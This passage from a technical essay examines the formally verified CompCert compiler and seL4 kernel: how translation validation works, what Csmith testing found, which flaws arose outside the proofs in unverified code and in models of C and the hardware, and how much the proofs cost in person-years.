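3: A = A + B
4: return A
```

In general this is the problem of colouring a graph. Each temporary is a point, a line joins any two that conflict, and the colours are registers and stack slots. No two points joined by a line may have the same colour. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best colouring of a large graph, so compilers use heuristics, which are hard to prove correct. In the 2009 version, Leroy left the code that proposes a colouring unproved and used a checker, proved correct in Coq, to test the result. The checker requires that conflicting temporaries have different locations, that no temporary occupies a processor register it conflicts with (such as one that a function call would overwrite), and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go into locations of the right kind. If any test fails, compilation stops.

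Suppose a bug in the heuristic puts both low and t1 in register A. With low = 3 and high = 10, line 1 would overwrite the 3 with 7. Line 2 would put 3 in B, and line 3 would add 7 and 3 and return 10 instead of 6. But low and t1 conflict, so the checker rejects the colouring and the user gets an error message instead of a wrong program.

The simulation proof for this pass shows why these tests are enough. Leroy's relation between states requires a temporary's value to equal the contents of its register only while the temporary is live. Requiring this of every temporary would fail after line 1 of the correct code, where high is still 10 in the RTL program but B contains 7. This mismatch is harmless because high is no longer live. An instruction that writes to a register can break the relation only if some other live temporary is in that register, and the checker has ruled this out.

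The same pattern works for any pass, or for a whole compiler. Suppose a function Validate(S, T) returns true or false, and someone has proved that whenever it returns true, T preserves the meaning of S. One can then run any unproved compiler, pass its output to Validate, and report an error unless the result is true. This combination satisfies CompCert's definition of a verified compiler, and Leroy points out that the guarantee is as strong as if someone had proved the unproved compiler itself. The technique is translation validation with a proved validator. The check on seL4's machine code is also translation validation, but its validator is not proved, since it relies on the results of SMT solvers being correct.

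Checking is attractive when the checker is much smaller and simpler than the producer. The colouring checker examines each conflict once, however the heuristic chose the colours. It doesn't test whether the colouring uses few registers, since that affects only the program's speed. If the theorem had required the best possible colouring, the check would have been far harder. Checking whole programs is also harder. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so a validator that never accepts a wrong translation must reject some correct ones. If the producer changes programs drastically, the checker may have to be nearly as complex as the producer to avoid frequently rejecting correct translations.

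A Coq function always returns the same output for the same input, but untrusted code outside Coq can keep hidden state between calls and return a different output the next time. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, give a small example in which Coq proves that a comparison is true, but the running program returns false. The comparison calls an outside function twice, and the function counts its calls. They note that CompCert's register allocator also keeps a few variables between calls and might return different allocations for the same code. The checker limits the harm as long as the compiler uses the same allocation that the checker examined.

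In 2013, CompCert's developers replaced the allocator with one that also relies on checking the result. Chamois CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* documents a separately maintained version with many more untrusted passes, most of which share one validator. *Formally Verifying Optimizations with Block Simulations* applies this kind of checking to optimisations that CompCert lacked, such as moving a calculation to where the program performs it less often. The official compiler still has no loop optimisations, and its code runs about 10% slower than code from GCC at its first optimisation level.

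### What Csmith found

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert independently as part of their three-year hunt for compiler bugs. Their generator, Csmith, writes random C programs. Most such programs are useless for testing compilers because they have undefined behaviour, in which case two compilers may produce different results and both be right. The 1999 C standard contains 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and another 52 points on which a compiler may choose freely. Csmith analyses each fragment as it writes it and discards those that could break a rule. Where that isn't enough, it adds checks to the program, for instance around arithmetic that might overflow.

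Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. When the compilers' checksums differed, any compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. This method can't find a mistake that all the compilers share, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers agree on a wrong result.

They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, five of which made commercial compilers. Of these bugs, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. The middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises intermediate code, contained 49 of the GCC bugs and at least 75 of the LLVM bugs.

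The most common cause was a faulty check of whether a sound optimisation was safe to apply. A compiler can shorten a test such as `(x == c1) || (x < c2)` to `x < c2` if c1 is less than c2, since the second comparison then covers the first. LLVM wrongly shortened `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3` because it compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large number. A simulation proof would have failed here, because the original and shortened code give different results when x is 0.

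"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports about six CPU-years of testing CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The tests found no middle-end bugs in CompCert, although they found some in every other compiler tested. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could not find silent miscompilations.

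Earlier versions had fared worse. Csmith found six silent miscompilations in them, all in the front end, in code without a proof. One of them affected this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is 0 or 1, and C treats it as a signed integer. Since −1 is less than either, the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would, because it converts −1 to 4,294,967,295. The program was already wrong when it reached the proved passes, which translated it faithfully. Partly in response, Leroy moved the rules for such conversions into the verified part of the compiler.

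Two further bugs were in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC. For a function that needed a lot of stack memory, CompCert produced the instruction `stwu r1, -44432(r1)`. The offset has only 16 bits, so it can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model did not include this limit, so the proof allowed an instruction that a real PowerPC can't encode. The developers had assumed that the assembler would catch such values, and it did. The researchers also made CompCert crash a handful of times. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a compiler that crashes produces no code.

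CompCert probably didn't do well just because it optimised less and so had fewer opportunities to go wrong, since simplicity didn't protect other compilers. TCC, which does not optimise across statements at all, was much buggier than GCC, and the researchers found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off.

A better reason for caution is that Csmith could not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the six CPU-years of testing covered none of these. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that other methods found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had nearly stopped finding any. They think a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler. The test result is therefore weak evidence that CompCert's optimiser is free of bugs, and the proof is stronger evidence. Testing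 is more useful for checking what the proof takes for granted, such as the definitions of C and of the processor, and the code around the verified core. All the wrong code that CompCert produced in the Csmith tests was caused by errors in these unverified parts.

### Two million more programs

CompCert has changed a good deal since 2011. For example, it now supports inlining, which copies a function's body into the place that calls it and so changes the program's structure. Leroy had once expected inlining to be very difficult to handle. Because of these changes, John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, tested the compiler again. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 without inlining and another million through version 2.1 with heavy inlining. For comparison, he used GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler), both with optimisation switched off.

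CompCert miscompiled none of the programs. Unoptimised GCC miscompiled one of the first million, and neither it nor unoptimised Clang miscompiled any of the second. If a million independent random programs produce no failure, the true failure rate on such programs is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. On this evidence, GCC and Clang without optimisation are hardly less reliable than CompCert. Regehr's case for CompCert is that it generates better code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation, and he expected them to miscompile a few programs in every million with optimisation on.

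In a reply to Regehr, Leroy credited Csmith with finding several nasty gaps in CompCert's new support for 64-bit integers, which made the back end stop with an internal error. These defects were in a proved part of the compiler, but none contradicted the theorem.

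## Flaws found outside the proofs

The internal errors that Csmith triggered in CompCert did no harm, but CompCert has silently produced wrong code in other cases. In some verified versions of seL4, a program could crash the whole system. No known failure of either program contradicts its theorems. The flaws lay in unverified code next to the verified code, in wrong descriptions of C or the processor, in unverified versions, or in behaviour that the specification leaves out. A bug in the proof assistant could also cause it to accept a false theorem, but neither project has reported such a case.

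### What each project takes on trust

In 2009, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache handling and hardware were correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions, which still include all of these except, for some processors, the compiler.

| Assumption in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GCC translates the kernel correctly | A tool checks the machine code for 32-bit Arm and, according to Trustworthy Systems, 64-bit RISC-V; elsewhere users still have to trust the compiler |
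| 600 lines of assembly code are correct | Still an assumption, for about 340 lines on Arm |
| 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into a valid state | Still an assumption |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Still an assumption |
| The kernel's own memory accesses behave as the model of C predicts | Still partly an informal argument |
| The hardware behaves as its model predicts | Still an assumption |

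The start-up code matters because the proof that every operation preserves an invariant applies only if the invariant holds to begin with. If this code left two kernel objects overlapping, all the later guarantees would rest on a false assumption. The group proved an earlier version of the code correct, but only down to the executable specification, not to C.

The informal argument concerns virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that translates the addresses in a program into locations in physical memory. The proof covers how the kernel uses this mechanism to separate programs. But the kernel's own memory accesses are translated too, while the model of C treats memory as a plain array of bytes. The team listed the conditions under which this simplification is accurate and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle can't check that the list is complete, and the Foundation admits that readers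 have to trust the team for this.

The proof also assumes that devices using direct memory access (DMA), which write to memory without going through the processor, are absent or well behaved. A network driver that runs outside the kernel cannot overwrite the kernel itself, but it could make the network card do so. The Foundation therefore says that the drivers for such devices need verifying too.

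The Foundation regards this list as a strength, since reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of many thousands of lines. But Monniaux and Boulmé, who audited CompCert's trusted computing base in 2022, warn that such a base may be larger than one would naively expect. CompCert's includes the compiler for OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and a tool that translates the Coq functions into OCaml. The translation tool sometimes has to switch off OCaml's type checks, and CompCert may be the only major project that uses it, so it has had little testing.

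CompCert relies on the C library and on conventions about how separately compiled functions exchange values. For example, when a 32-bit number is passed in a 64-bit register, some platforms require the unused half to contain zeros, others require copies of the sign bit, and others allow anything. CompCert's formal model doesn't describe registers in this detail, so the developers have to keep the generated code consistent with each platform's convention by hand.

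Compiling seL4 with CompCert would not by itself remove the compiler from seL4's list of assumptions. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, explained in a passage quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé that the two projects use different logics and that nobody can be certain they define C in the same way. A theorem about the kernel under Isabelle's definition might not hold under CompCert's. Heiser therefore preferred translation validation of GCC's output. Connecting two verified programs requires a further proof that the assumptions of one match the guarantees of the other.

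### Unverified code next to the verified code

CompCert's last proved translation produces a data structure, which unproved OCaml code then prints as text for an assembler. That code also expands pseudo-instructions such as "copy this block of memory", each of which stands for several real instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé found that most of CompCert's bugs were in this unproved stage.

The worst of them was in the memory copy, which the compiler also uses when a program copies a structure. Copying needs registers for the source and destination addresses, and a scratch register to hold each piece of data in transit. If the source address is in register 1 and the code also uses register 1 as its scratch register, the first load overwrites the address with data and the next load reads from the wrong place. CompCert has to test for these clashes, and one of its tests was wrong on 32-bit Arm,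 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V. The assembler and linker accepted the result, so the user got a faulty program without any warning.

Another bug affected the fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates a × b + c in one step. CompCert printed some of these instructions with the operands in the wrong order, which could turn 2 × 3 + 4 into 3 × 4 + 2 and give 14 instead of 10. CompCert generates these instructions only when the programmer asks for them, so the bug went unnoticed for some time. In a separately maintained version of CompCert for the KVX processor, randomly generated programs revealed that the printing code wrote "and" where it should have written "not and".

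The PowerPC bug that Csmith found did no harm because it produced instructions with numbers too large to encode, which the assembler rejected. The assembler would have accepted a valid instruction even if it was the wrong one. Similar oversized numbers later turned up in CompCert for 64-bit Arm and in CakeML, a verified compiler for a different language.

Monniaux and Boulmé attribute these bugs to the large number of instructions and register combinations, which nobody had tested systematically. They recommend such tests and moving the decisions into proved code. CompCert could have a separate pseudo-instruction for each way of copying memory, and a proved function could choose between them. The unproved code would then only have to print a fixed sequence. They also note that academics have paid much more attention to the translation from Coq to OCaml, where they found no bugs that affected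 CompCert.

seL4 had a comparable flaw in the code that switches between threads, which the proof assumes to be correct. When the kernel switches, it has to save the registers of the old thread and load those of the new one. Until July 2026 it failed to do this for PAR_EL1, a register that an Arm processor uses for the results of address translations. If one guest operating system wrote to this register and the kernel then switched to another guest that wrote to it too, the first guest could read back the wrong value. The seL4 Foundation rated the flaw as medium and confirmed that it affected verified versions. On 32-bit Arm it had been there in every earlier release.

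GCC 14.2 miscompiled `seL4_Yield` on RISC-V, a problem fixed in the same release. A program calls this library routine to give up the processor. The routine is part of the program that calls the kernel, so checking the kernel's machine code would not have caught the error.

### Wrong descriptions of C and of the processor

Before CompCert's proved passes begin, an unproved step called elaboration works out what each name in the program refers to. The following program, adapted from an example by Monniaux and Boulmé, shows what it got wrong:

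```c
char codes[] = {7, 8, 9};

int main() {
    char codes[] = {5, 6, 7, 8}, copy[sizeof(codes)];
    return sizeof(copy);
}
```

Under C's rules, the inner `codes` array hides the outer one as soon as the program declares it, so `copy` should have four elements. CompCert used the outer array and gave `copy` three. A program that wrote to the fourth element would have been correct C, but its compiled version would have written outside the array. The proved passes could not correct the mistake, because the program they received already contained the wrong size.

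Other wrong descriptions had done no damage by the time people found them, although they could have. A Coq file lists which registers each pseudo-instruction overwrites, and the proofs rely on this list. It was wrong for several pseudo-instructions on 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V. CompCert apparently never kept lasting data in the registers concerned, so its output was still right. But Monniaux and Boulmé show how a programmer could have added a faulty optimisation without any proof failing:

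1. When one function calls another, the processor puts the address to return to in a particular register. A function that makes further calls has to save this address first, because each call overwrites the register.
2. A function that makes no calls can skip the saving, which makes it faster. CompCert already does this to some extent on PowerPC.
3. To add this optimisation on 64-bit Arm, a programmer would have to prove that nothing else in such a function overwrites the register.
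4. According to the list, no pseudo-instruction does, so the proof succeeds.
5. In reality, some pseudo-instructions use the register as scratch space. A function containing one of them would return to the wrong place.

Every step of this proof would be valid, so Coq would be right to accept it, and rereading the proof would not reveal the error. To find the error, someone would have to compare the list with the code it describes or run the compiled function.

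The KVX version contained a subtler mistake about the hardware. Its processor can load from memory speculatively, and a speculative load from an invalid address returns 0 instead of stopping the program. The developers modeled this rule, but CompCert counts any address outside the program's variables as invalid, while the processor counts only those outside the much larger pages of memory that the program may access. A speculative load from just past the end of a variable would return 0 in the model and leftover data on a real machine. The developers corrected the model so that the result could be any value.

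CompCert's model also assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, a proved optimisation could therefore delete a programmer's check for failure as unnecessary, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does so. They think the best way to increase trust in the compiler would be to validate its model against real processors. Other researchers have tested a formal description of Arm's instructions against Arm's own test suite, but CompCert's model of the processor is too abstract to use that description directly.

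A wrong assumption about hardware also left seL4 open to a crash. On 32-bit Arm, a program can ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory, for example to write the cached contents back to main memory. A program that had removed the page table for that page still had a capability for the page, but the page's address was no longer mapped to memory. The kernel did not check for this, so the cache instruction caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the whole system. The flaw affected all earlier releases, including verified ones, and the Foundation rated it as critical. Two common frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the crash, which limits the danger in practice.

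The theorem that seL4 cannot crash holds only under its assumptions, and one of them was false in this crash. The model assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's memory. Klein and colleagues had pointed out in 2009 that this is true only if the kernel uses the operations correctly, and that they relied on conventional testing to check this. The model did not require the address to be valid, so nobody had to prove that it was. Klein and colleagues had also suggested adding such requirements to the model as assertions, so that the proof would fail if the kernel did not meet them.

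An earlier cache flaw let programs read memory that the kernel was supposed to have cleared. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), the kernel wrote zeros over the old contents, but on some Arm platforms the zeros did not immediately reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old data. The Foundation considered this hard to exploit because systems should not reuse memory across security boundaries anyway. It acknowledged that the flaw "breaks functional correctness" in the sense that cleared memory might not look cleared.

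In August 2026, the seL4 Foundation still claimed that the verified code had never had a functional correctness defect. This is defensible if a defect means that the C code departs from the abstract specification, because the specification and the model did not rule out either cache flaw. But the check missing in the cache crash was presumably a few lines of ordinary C. Whether its absence counts as a defect in verified code or as a false assumption is partly a matter of classification, and the difference matters little to someone whose system has crashed. The Foundation also describes the defects found in the unverified parts of verified versions as small, although it had rated the one behind the crash as critical a month earlier.

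### Versions without a proof

Between July 2024 and July 2026, the Foundation reported seven security-relevant flaws in its release notes. Four were in versions of the kernel that had no proof:

| Release | Flaw | Verified versions affected? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Crash when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor, on several cores | no | critical |
| 13.0.0 | Crash during cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm | no | critical |
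| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory still readable on Arm | apparently | medium |
| 14.0.0 | Crash caused by wrong records of virtual processors on x86 | no | critical |
| 16.0.0 | Crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | yes | critical |
| 16.0.0 | Virtual machine escape on x86 | no | critical |
| 16.0.0 | Register not saved between threads on Arm | yes | medium |

The virtual machine escape was the most serious of these. An operating system running inside a virtual machine, together with the program that manages the virtual machine, could make the kernel jump to an address of their choice and run any code with the kernel's full privileges. This defeats isolation, which is the kernel's main purpose. The bug had been present since version 13.0.0. The functional correctness proof for 64-bit x86 does not cover the option for running virtual machines, so anyone who switched on that option lost the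 protection of the proof.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another flaw in the same x86 option. The kernel kept incorrect records of its virtual processors, and a program with the right capabilities could crash the system by creating several virtual processors from one block of memory. Every release from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 had this bug. It broke the rules about creating and deleting objects, and many of the invariants in the verified versions concern those rules, so a proof would very probably have exposed it.

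These flaws allow a rough comparison of verified and unverified code written by the same community in the same style. The unverified code had crashes and a complete loss of isolation. All known flaws in the verified versions were at the boundary with the hardware. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of proof, because the code that supports virtual machines and multiple cores is also complicated and less thoroughly tested. Still, developers had been careful with this code too, and users had run it for years.

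Outsiders have increasingly examined the parts that the proofs do not cover. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported two potential problems with address-translation code, although neither had caused an error. Later in 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced version 17.0.0, for which developers had audited the unverified code inside verified versions. It thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. The proofs also helped the auditors by showing which parts of the kernel needed attention.

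### What the specification leaves out

Code can meet its specification and still do something nobody wanted. On 64-bit Arm, a program that managed a virtual machine could write to the machine's timer registers, and under certain circumstances seL4 would later restore the old values. One of the two people who discovered this was working on the integrity proof, which must show that a component's data changes only when the policy permits it. The previous year's release had already included a build configuration for the functional correctness proof on this processor. So either the abstract specification had allowed the writes to be lost, or the flaw was in register-handling code that the proof assumed was correct. Proving a second, more direct statement of what users want can expose mistakes that a functional correctness proof misses.

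The largest known omission in seL4's confidentiality theorem is time. A processor has a cache, a small fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and programs share it. Suppose the policy allows no information to flow from component H to component L, but H has a secret bit that L wants to know:

1. L reads some of its own data, which puts copies in part of the cache.
2. H runs. If the bit is 1, it reads a table that uses the same part of the cache and so pushes L's copies out. If the bit is 0, it reads a different table and leaves them alone.
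3. L reads its data again and measures how long this takes. If the read is slow, the copies are gone and the bit is 1.

L never reads anything that belongs to H, and its own data is the same in both cases, so only the time differs. The model used in the proof includes memory and registers, but not the contents of the cache or the time each access takes. The two runs are therefore identical for L in the model, and the theorem is true, although on a real machine L obtains the bit from the timing.

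The Foundation lists the assumption that its model includes every relevant channel, and says that this is not the case. This gap does not affect integrity or functional correctness, because L can observe H but cannot change anything that belongs to H. Attacks such as Spectre, which exploit instructions that a processor executes speculatively, also use timing to extract secrets. Rowhammer attacks change stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, which violates the assumption that the hardware works.

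To prove that there are no timing channels, researchers would need a model of everything that affects how long an instruction takes, and the kernel would need a way to separate or reset those things when it switches between components. Manufacturers don't always publish this information. Arm, for example, stopped publishing instruction times. The proof would also apply only to a particular processor, or to processors whose manufacturers kept a precise set of promises about them.

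### Errors in the proof checker

A bug in the proof assistant could make it accept a proof of something false. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug in Coq per year. One of these involved data types with more than 255 alternatives and allowed users to prove a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, they could then have proved any compiler correct, even a broken one.

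Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless think that such a bug is very unlikely to have affected CompCert. A developer would have to trigger it by accident while proving a false statement about an optimisation, without anyone noticing anything odd in the proof. The optimisation would also have to be wrong so rarely that tests did not reveal the error. A more mundane risk is that somebody switches off one of Coq's safety checks to finish a proof. A separate checking program can list where this has happened, and it finds none in CompCert.

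seL4 depends on a different set of tools. Isabelle has a small core, and a separate program can check its proofs again. The Foundation concedes that two of the solvers that compare the C code with the machine code, Z3 and SONOLAR, do not offer the same assurance. Its advice to anyone worried about the proof is to worry about the assumptions first, which agrees with the record of both projects so far.

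### Verified distributed systems

The same pattern appears in verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, through code review and testing, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Most were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, and the others were in specifications and verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, which are a common source of errors in unverified systems.

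Unlike the audit of CompCert, this study found errors in the tools that decide whether a proof has succeeded. In one case, the software around the prover would report success even if the prover crashed. This flaw was not in the prover's logic, and someone who read only the final message would not notice it.

The researchers concluded that the bugs came from a small part of the trusted computing base, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. They built testing tools for this part that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

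## What the proofs cost in people and years

Programmers wrote the seL4 kernel in about two person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. In 2009, Leroy estimated that CompCert and its proof had taken about three person-years. Other figures for both projects differ mostly because they count different parts of the work.

### Which seL4 figure counts what

Klein and colleagues broke down the effort for the kernel and its functional correctness proof in 2014:

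| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2 person-years |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Proof tools, libraries and logical frameworks | 9 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Setting up the translator for the executable specification | 3 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 person-years |
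| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 person-years |
| Total | 22.7 person-years |

The prototype and the C code together took the 2.2 person-years usually quoted for the kernel. The rest of the work took 20.5 person-years, which people round to 20. The two refinement proofs, which are the proof work specific to seL4, took 11 of these.

The kernel itself took relatively little effort to build. A team in Karlsruhe needed about 6 person-years for a comparable microkernel, Pistachio, although the team had built a microkernel before. SLOCCount, a tool that calculates development effort from the number of lines of code, estimates 4 person-years for seL4. Prototyping the kernel in Haskell first therefore probably saved work, and Klein and colleagues recommended this approach in 2009 even to developers who don't intend to prove anything.

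Some sources also give a total of 25 person-years. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* explains that this figure covers all parts of the project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the same total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. The dropped work probably explains most of the difference from 22.7. Klein also attributes about 12 person-years to verifying the kernel itself, presumably the 11 for the refinement proofs plus the months spent on the two specifications.

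These are rough estimates, which the group calls conservative. The group recorded each contributor's hours weekly only for some of the later proofs. The totals leave out the decades that other people had spent developing Isabelle.

The lowest figure, 6 person-years, is the team's 2009 forecast for a similar proof of a new kernel. Including the kernel itself, the forecast was 8 person-years. Klein's range is 8 to 10, and he assumes that the same team would work on similar code. Reusing the tools would only cut the first proof's 20 person-years to 11, so the forecast also assumes that the team would work almost twice as fast on the second proof. A team new to the method would also have to learn it.

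The group's comparisons with ordinary development depend on which of these figures it uses. In 2009 it wrote that a verified kernel would cost twice as much as a conventional one, based on its forecast of 8 person-years and SLOCCount's estimate of 4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, later put verification at about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering, which is closer to what the project actually spent. The total effort was ten times the 2.2 person-years that the kernel took.

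### What the later proofs added

Thanks to refinement, the later security proofs took much less work. The proof of integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months. The group estimates that proving the same properties directly about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, more than five times as much, and only half of that went into the confidentiality proof itself:

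- Changing the scheduler, so that its decisions could not leak information between components, took 1.8 person-months.
- Removing choices that a secret could influence from the abstract specification, and repairing the existing proofs, took 18.5.
- Proving confidentiality took 20.4.

Checking the machine code took about 2 person-years of work by two people at different institutions over 20 months. Another 2 person-years went into a formal language for describing which component holds which capabilities, and a proof connecting it to the abstract specification. Verifying the optimised code for sending messages took 5 person-months. By 2014 the total was about 31 person-years, including the original 22.7.

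The proofs have grown accordingly. In 2009 they were 200,000 lines of Isabelle, enough to fill about 3,500 printed pages. By 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines, and a few years later to more than 600,000. At that time the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of work in Isabelle, contained about 1.4 million lines, an average of 4,700 per entry.

### Why CompCert took less

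*Formal certification of a compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2006) gave the proof for the second half of the compiler, from the intermediate language Cminor to PowerPC assembly. By 2009 the proof reached from a large subset of C to assembly, and Leroy reported 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. Of those lines, 14% were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the meaning of the languages and 76% were proof, so each line of the compiler needed between five and six lines of proof. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gave 50,000 lines and four person-years. Figures of 100,000 lines and six person-years also circulate, and would fit a later, larger version of the compiler.

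CompCert took less work partly because Leroy wrote the verified parts of the compiler as functions in Coq, so he could reason about them directly. The seL4 team had to prove things about C code that changes shared memory through pointers, and first had to build the framework for doing so. A compiler also has a simple specification, whereas the seL4 team had to specify every kernel call. Finally, CompCert's passes are largely independent. Each took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of specification and proof, and the passes shared another 10,000 lines on things like machine arithmetic and memory.

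The two teams may have worked at a similar pace. CompCert's 42,000 lines took three person-years, or 14,000 lines per person-year. seL4's two refinement proofs have 165,000 lines and took 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. The comparison is rough because a line of Coq and a line of Isabelle don't take the same amount of work, but it suggests that seL4 took more person-years mainly because its proof was longer.

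### The cost of changing verified code

Developers have to repair a proof whenever the code changes. The cost of doing so depends much more on what the change affects than on how many lines it has:

| Change to seL4 | Time to build it | Time to verify it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines several existing calls | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
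| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities are a shortcut for programs that send a request and wait for the answer. The kernel gives the receiver a capability to reply, which works once and then disappears. Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as had gone into the proof until then.

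The small change took a lot of proof work because of the invariants. Before the change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in controlled circumstances, and the proof relied on this. After it, sending a request could create a capability, and answering the request would delete one. Both operations are safe only under a long list of conditions, so the team had to prove these conditions for many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions were false on those paths, and the team then had to either find a separate argument for the special case or change an invariant and prove it again for the whole kernel.

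One invariant is that a thread is waiting for a reply whenever a capability to reply to it exists. If an unrelated operation can wake the thread for another reason, that operation must now also delete the capability, or it breaks the invariant. So even code that has nothing to do with requests and replies needs a new proof, and perhaps a new line of C.

A simple count shows how such work grows. Imagine a kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants. Its developers have to show that every operation preserves every invariant, which makes 50 × 150 = 7,500 claims. Now they add a feature with 10 operations and 30 invariants:

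1. The 10 new operations must preserve all 180 invariants, which makes 1,800 claims.
2. The 50 old operations must preserve the 30 new invariants, which makes another 1,500.

The kernel has 20% more operations and 20% more invariants, but 44% more claims. Most claims are easy because most operations never touch the data that a given invariant describes, and Isabelle can prove many of them automatically. The developers still have to prove the hard ones themselves.

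At the other extreme, verifying the system call that combines existing calls took less than a week, presumably because a sequence of calls preserves all the invariants if each call does. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces fell in between. These features hardly affected the old invariants but required many new ones, which every operation in the kernel had to preserve. The change added 37% to the Haskell code and altered 12% of the existing code. Verifying it took 32% of the time already spent on the proof, so the effort in this case was roughly proportional to the amount of new code.

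Invariants also took up more than half of the seL4-specific work in the original proof, accounting for 80% of the 8 person-years spent proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one. This work saved some effort later. In one optimisation, the programmers knew from the invariants that certain cases could not occur, so they reduced a change of about 20 lines to one. Verified code also needs no fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a frequent reason for changing code.

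The effort of repairing proofs influences which changes the developers make. They try new ideas in an experimental branch and discuss them with the verification team before adding them to the verified kernel. When the team verified the fast code for sending messages, it found a few rare errors, and the extra checks raised the time to send a message from 224 processor cycles to 259. Further optimisation reduced this to 227, while an unverified version took 188. The group saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version but doubted that the gain would be worth the effort. It also accepted interrupt delays about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because shortening them would have required more points at which the kernel can be interrupted, and so more invariants that are hard to prove.

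### From ten thousand lines to a million

If 8,700 lines of C took 11 person-years, a million lines at the same rate would take about 1,260:

> 11 × 1,000,000 / 8,700 ≈ 1,260 person-years

A team of 300 would need a little over four years. This estimate is low because it counts all 8,700 lines, and the proof covers only 7,500. Counting only those 7,500 raises the total to about 1,470 person-years. Using all 8,700 lines and the forecast of 6 person-years for a second kernel gives about 690. All three calculations assume that effort grows in proportion to code.

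Daniel Matichuk and colleagues tested part of this assumption on the seL4 proofs and two other projects. Klein, Andronick and colleagues combine their result with two related ones:

- The length of the specification for each kernel call is roughly proportional to the length of the C code that implements it.
- The effort for a proof is roughly proportional to its length, though the rate differs between sets of data.
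- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. They measure that size by the number of distinct definitions in the statement, so a statement with twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long.

Put together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the amount of code. A million lines is about 115 times the size of seL4, so the estimate becomes:

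> 11 × 115² ≈ 145,000 person-years

Neither figure can be used as a forecast. The quadratic result is about individual statements within a project, and nobody has shown that the statements in a larger project grow in proportion to its specification. The fit is also good only if one leaves out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. These are easy to identify once the proof is finished, but before then an expert has to guess. When other researchers examined about 200 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, they found a good fit in only about 50. The entries that fitted best were mostly about software, so the result is more relevant here than to mathematics.

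Which estimate is closer depends on how the million lines fit together. If they form 115 separate parts, each about the size of seL4 and relying only on a short description of the others, the team can verify the parts one at a time, and the total stays near 1,260 person-years. If every part can change the data of every other, the number of claims to prove grows as in the example with operations and invariants, and the total moves towards the quadratic estimate. A microkernel is hard to verify for its size because its parts depend heavily on one another. Klein therefore expects application code, and the parts of an operating system that run outside the kernel, to be easier to verify on a large scale. CompCert supports this expectation, since its passes are largely independent.

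Nevertheless, when Klein wrote, he considered it infeasible to prove functional correctness for systems with millions of lines of code, however well structured. Even the linear estimate is about 50 times the effort of the whole seL4 project. All these estimates assume that people write the proofs, and AI could change that.

### Is proof cheaper than certification?

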